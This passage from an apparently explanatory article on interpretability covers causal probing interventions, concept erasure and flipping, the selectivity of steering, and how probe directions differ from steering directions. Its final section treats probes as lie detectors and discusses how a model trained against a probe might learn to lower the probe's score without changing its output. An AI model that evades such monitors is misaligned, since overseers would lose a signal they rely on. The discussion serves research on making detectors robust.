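2. Erase the concept from the activations, or flip it to its opposite value.
3. Run the remaining layers on the edited activations.
4. Compare the output with the original.

In the opening example, flipping t would change nothing and flipping n would reverse every answer. But this reasoning works only if the edit changes the intended concept and leaves others alone. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, call these two requirements completeness and selectivity. They measure both with validation probes, which they train separately from the probes that guide the edit. For concepts with two values, the definitions are

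completeness of a flip = p

completeness of an erasure = 1 − 2 |p − ½|

selectivity = 1 − |q′ − q| / max(q, 1 − q)

For a flip, p is the probability that the validation probe gives to the new value after the edit. For an erasure, p is the probability it gives to either value, which should be ½. q and q′ are the probabilities of one value of the other concept before and after the edit. Suppose a flip from true to false gives "false" a probability of 0.8 but also lowers that of "plausible" from 0.9 to 0.6. Completeness is then 0.8, selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9 = 0.67, and their harmonic mean, which Canby and colleagues call reliability, is 0.73.

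Correlated concepts make it harder to achieve both. In the earlier 90/10 example, a regularised truth probe had a score of about t + ½n, so its direction is v = (1, 0.5). An edit of strength α along this direction gives

h′ = h − α (v·h / v·v) v

An edit with α = 1 projects the direction out, and larger values push the activations past the probe's boundary. True statements change as follows, and false ones mirror them:

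| Strength α | True, plausible (t, n) | True, implausible (t, n) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| 1.5 | (−0.8, 0.1) | (0.4, −1.3) |
| 3 | (−2.6, −0.8) | (−0.2, −1.6) |

With α = 1.5, the edit reverses truth in the agreeing statements but not in the conflict cases, which require α above 2.5. Plausibility in the agreeing statements already reverses once α exceeds 1.67, so an edit strong enough to reverse truth in every statement also reverses plausibility in 90% of them. The model that answers only by plausibility would then change 900 of its 1,000 answers, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it uses truth.

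In the example, training the probe on balanced data solves this problem, because v becomes (1, 0) and an edit with α = 2 flips only truth. Erasure raises another problem, because plausibility still predicts truth for 90% of ordinary statements after t is set to zero. If complete erasure means that nothing in the activations predicts truth, it has to damage plausibility too. Canby and colleagues avoid this by training their validation probes on data in which the two concepts are independent.

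### Erasing compared with flipping

Canby and colleagues compared six methods on BERT, using sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door", where the model must prefer "locks" to "lock". The target was whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural, and the other concept was the same property of the noun just before the verb ("keys"). These are the final-layer results for four of the methods, each at its most reliable setting:

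| Method | Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Linear erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Linear flip | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Flip guided by a neural-network probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes the activations to the other side of the classifiers' boundaries, so the kind of edit must account for much of the difference. Canby and colleagues suggest that erasure does badly because it produces activations that match no real sentence. Changing "boy" to "boys" gives a normal sentence, but erasing number doesn't, because every English subject is singular or plural. The validation probes were not trained on such activations, so the low completeness scores for erasure may be due as much to the measure as to the erasure itself.

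Stronger edits were generally more complete and less selective. Correlation between the concepts cannot be the only reason, since the counts for the test sentences imply a correlation of only about 0.17. Flips guided by neural-network probes were the most reliable method in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12.

BERT chose the correct verb 98.6% of the time before any edit, but almost never after an AlterRep edit at most of the strengths tested. This is good evidence that its predictions depend on the information AlterRep changed. But BERT predicts the word directly from the final layer, so the result is weak evidence about how earlier layers use the subject's number.

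### Does steering one concept leave the others alone?

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined selectivity with four known concepts. They generated 382,459 sentences from a grammar that labels each one for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings", for example, is active, present, positive and about science. They controlled the correlation between two labels, such as "science" and "positive", by repeating sentences that have both. The two labels were uncorrelated in the test sentences.

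They trained linear probes and feature dictionaries on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. A feature dictionary, or sparse autoencoder, learns without labels to represent activations as combinations of many features, only some of which are active at a time. The probes identified the concepts about equally well at training correlations up to 0.5 and less well above that, but they outperformed the dictionaries up to 0.9. One type of dictionary, trained on differences between pairs of activations, remained stable even at a correlation of 1. Most dictionary features responded to only one concept, though fully recovering a concept usually took about ten features.

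Mueller and colleagues then steered the models by setting the feature most correlated with a concept to five times its maximum value, and used probes on the final layer to measure how the log-odds of every concept changed. Steering raised the target concept but also moved others. The researchers divided the change in the target by the summed changes in all values of the other three concepts. This ratio averaged between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model, the dictionary and the training correlation. Even at 0.84, the seven to nine other values together moved more than the target, although each moved less on average.

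Higher correlation in the training data did not consistently make steering less selective. Interactions between features also don't explain why steering each feature changed several concepts, because steering two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects (R² of at least 0.98).

Changing a feature that responds to one concept can therefore affect several concepts. The experiment steered dictionary features rather than probe directions, and measured the effects with probes rather than in written text, so the side effects may be larger or smaller for a truth probe.

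### Which components produce the probe's score?

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* traces the components that contribute to a probe's score and compares them with those that contribute to the next token. The components are sparse features that approximate the model's MLPs. The table shows what happened in Gemma-2-2B when the researchers switched off each group:

| Components switched off | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truth score | Next token changed |
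|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Those contributing only to the probe | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Those contributing only to the next token | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Those contributing to both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, switching off the probe-only components lowered the score by 60% without changing any next tokens. For truth, the probe-only components accounted for a smaller part of the score, and switching them off changed a quarter of the next tokens. Switching off the shared components removed 93% of the truth score, so the truth probe relies heavily on parts of the network that also affect the output.

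Looking only at the most likely next token is a narrow test of use, because the edit may change the token's probability or affect text written later. The truth result also lacks a useful replication, because the probe on the second model, Llama-3.2-1B, was only 55% accurate.

Tracing can also reveal confounds. One of the most informative features for the truth score fires on place names, and another on personal names and academic institutions. The training data included many statements about cities, so part of the score may depend on subject matter rather than truth.

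### The best direction for reading and for steering

Researchers often steer a model by adding a probe's direction to its activations, but the direction that best classifies a concept can differ from the one along which the concept varies. In the earlier example, adding the widest-margin direction would change a second feature as well as truth.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this difference in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They tested a range of directions

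w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δ

where Δ is the difference of means, Σ is the covariance within each class and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for variation within the classes, while a very large one gives the difference of means. They compared all directions at the same side effect, measured by how much steering changed next-token predictions on unrelated sentences.

For both truthfulness and sentiment, probing worked best when λ was close to the average variance per dimension, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times the average variance, which gives a direction much closer to the difference of means. When λ equalled the average variance, where probing was near its best, the direction shifted the model towards true answers only 21% to 64% as strongly as the difference of means did.

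The angle between the probe's direction and the difference of means explains much of this gap. Their cosine similarity was only 0.25 to 0.46, so adding the probe's direction moved the activations mostly perpendicular to the difference of means. With the side effect held fixed, the push along the probe's direction could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as the push along the difference of means, which was too little to make up for this.

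The best probe for sentiment initially steered about as well as the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker traced this largely to using different texts for probing and steering. With matched texts, the direction at λ equal to the average variance steered sentiment only 22% to 54% as strongly as the difference of means. The optimum for steering remained closer to the difference of means in all six combinations of model and concept, and in 59 of 60 combinations when they also varied the layer.

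A weak steering effect is poor evidence that the model does not use the concept a probe detects, because another direction for the same concept may have a much stronger effect. A strong effect is not conclusive either, because a confounded direction can also push a model towards answering "true", as Marks and Tegmark's likelihood direction did.

### Does a detector need to read what the model uses?

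Someone who only wants to detect false statements or lies could reply that none of this matters. A barometer can help forecast a storm without measuring what causes it, and a monitor can likewise use any signal that tracks the concept. Sadeghi and Becker's results support this reply, since the direction that steers best is usually worse for detection than the best probe.

Another experiment used a probe only to decide when to steer models toward answering "I don't know" instead of guessing. Steering every question along the difference of means turned many errors made under uncertainty into refusals, but also lost some correct answers. Steering only the questions flagged by the probe reduced this loss from 7 to 2 percentage points in Llama and kept 65% of the benefit. In Qwen, it reduced the loss from about 3 points to 0.8 and kept 84%. In Gemma, there was little loss to prevent. The target,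 set in advance, was to keep at least 80% of the benefit with no more than half the loss. The probe met it only in Qwen, and a simpler rule based on the uncertainty of the first answer token met it only in Llama. The probe was useful even though its direction was not the one that changed the behaviour, but it was not clearly better than the simpler rule.

It is harder to ensure that the detector tracks the concept reliably where it is deployed. *Probing the Probes* shows how much accuracy can come from correlated features. For each of 148 visual concepts, such as "horse", the researchers collected images that a standard probe had wrongly flagged as containing the object. They then trained a new probe to detect these images. The new probes had no labelled examples of the object, yet they averaged 74% accuracy at detecting it, compared with 81% for the standard probes and 50% for guessing.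 Such a probe for horses may be useful as long as they keep appearing in similar surroundings, but it could fail when they don't.

A detector that passes every test in its intended setting can also stop working if the model changes. The toxicity result shows that a large part of a probe's score can disappear while the next token stays the same. If developers trained a model to keep the probe's score low, the model might learn a similar change and still produce the same output. This would probably be harder with the truth probe, since switching off the components behind most of its score changed two-thirds of the next tokens. A detector may therefore be harder to evade if it depends on information the model needs. But the researchers switched off these components by hand, so the experiment does not show whether training would teach a model to evade a detector in the same way.
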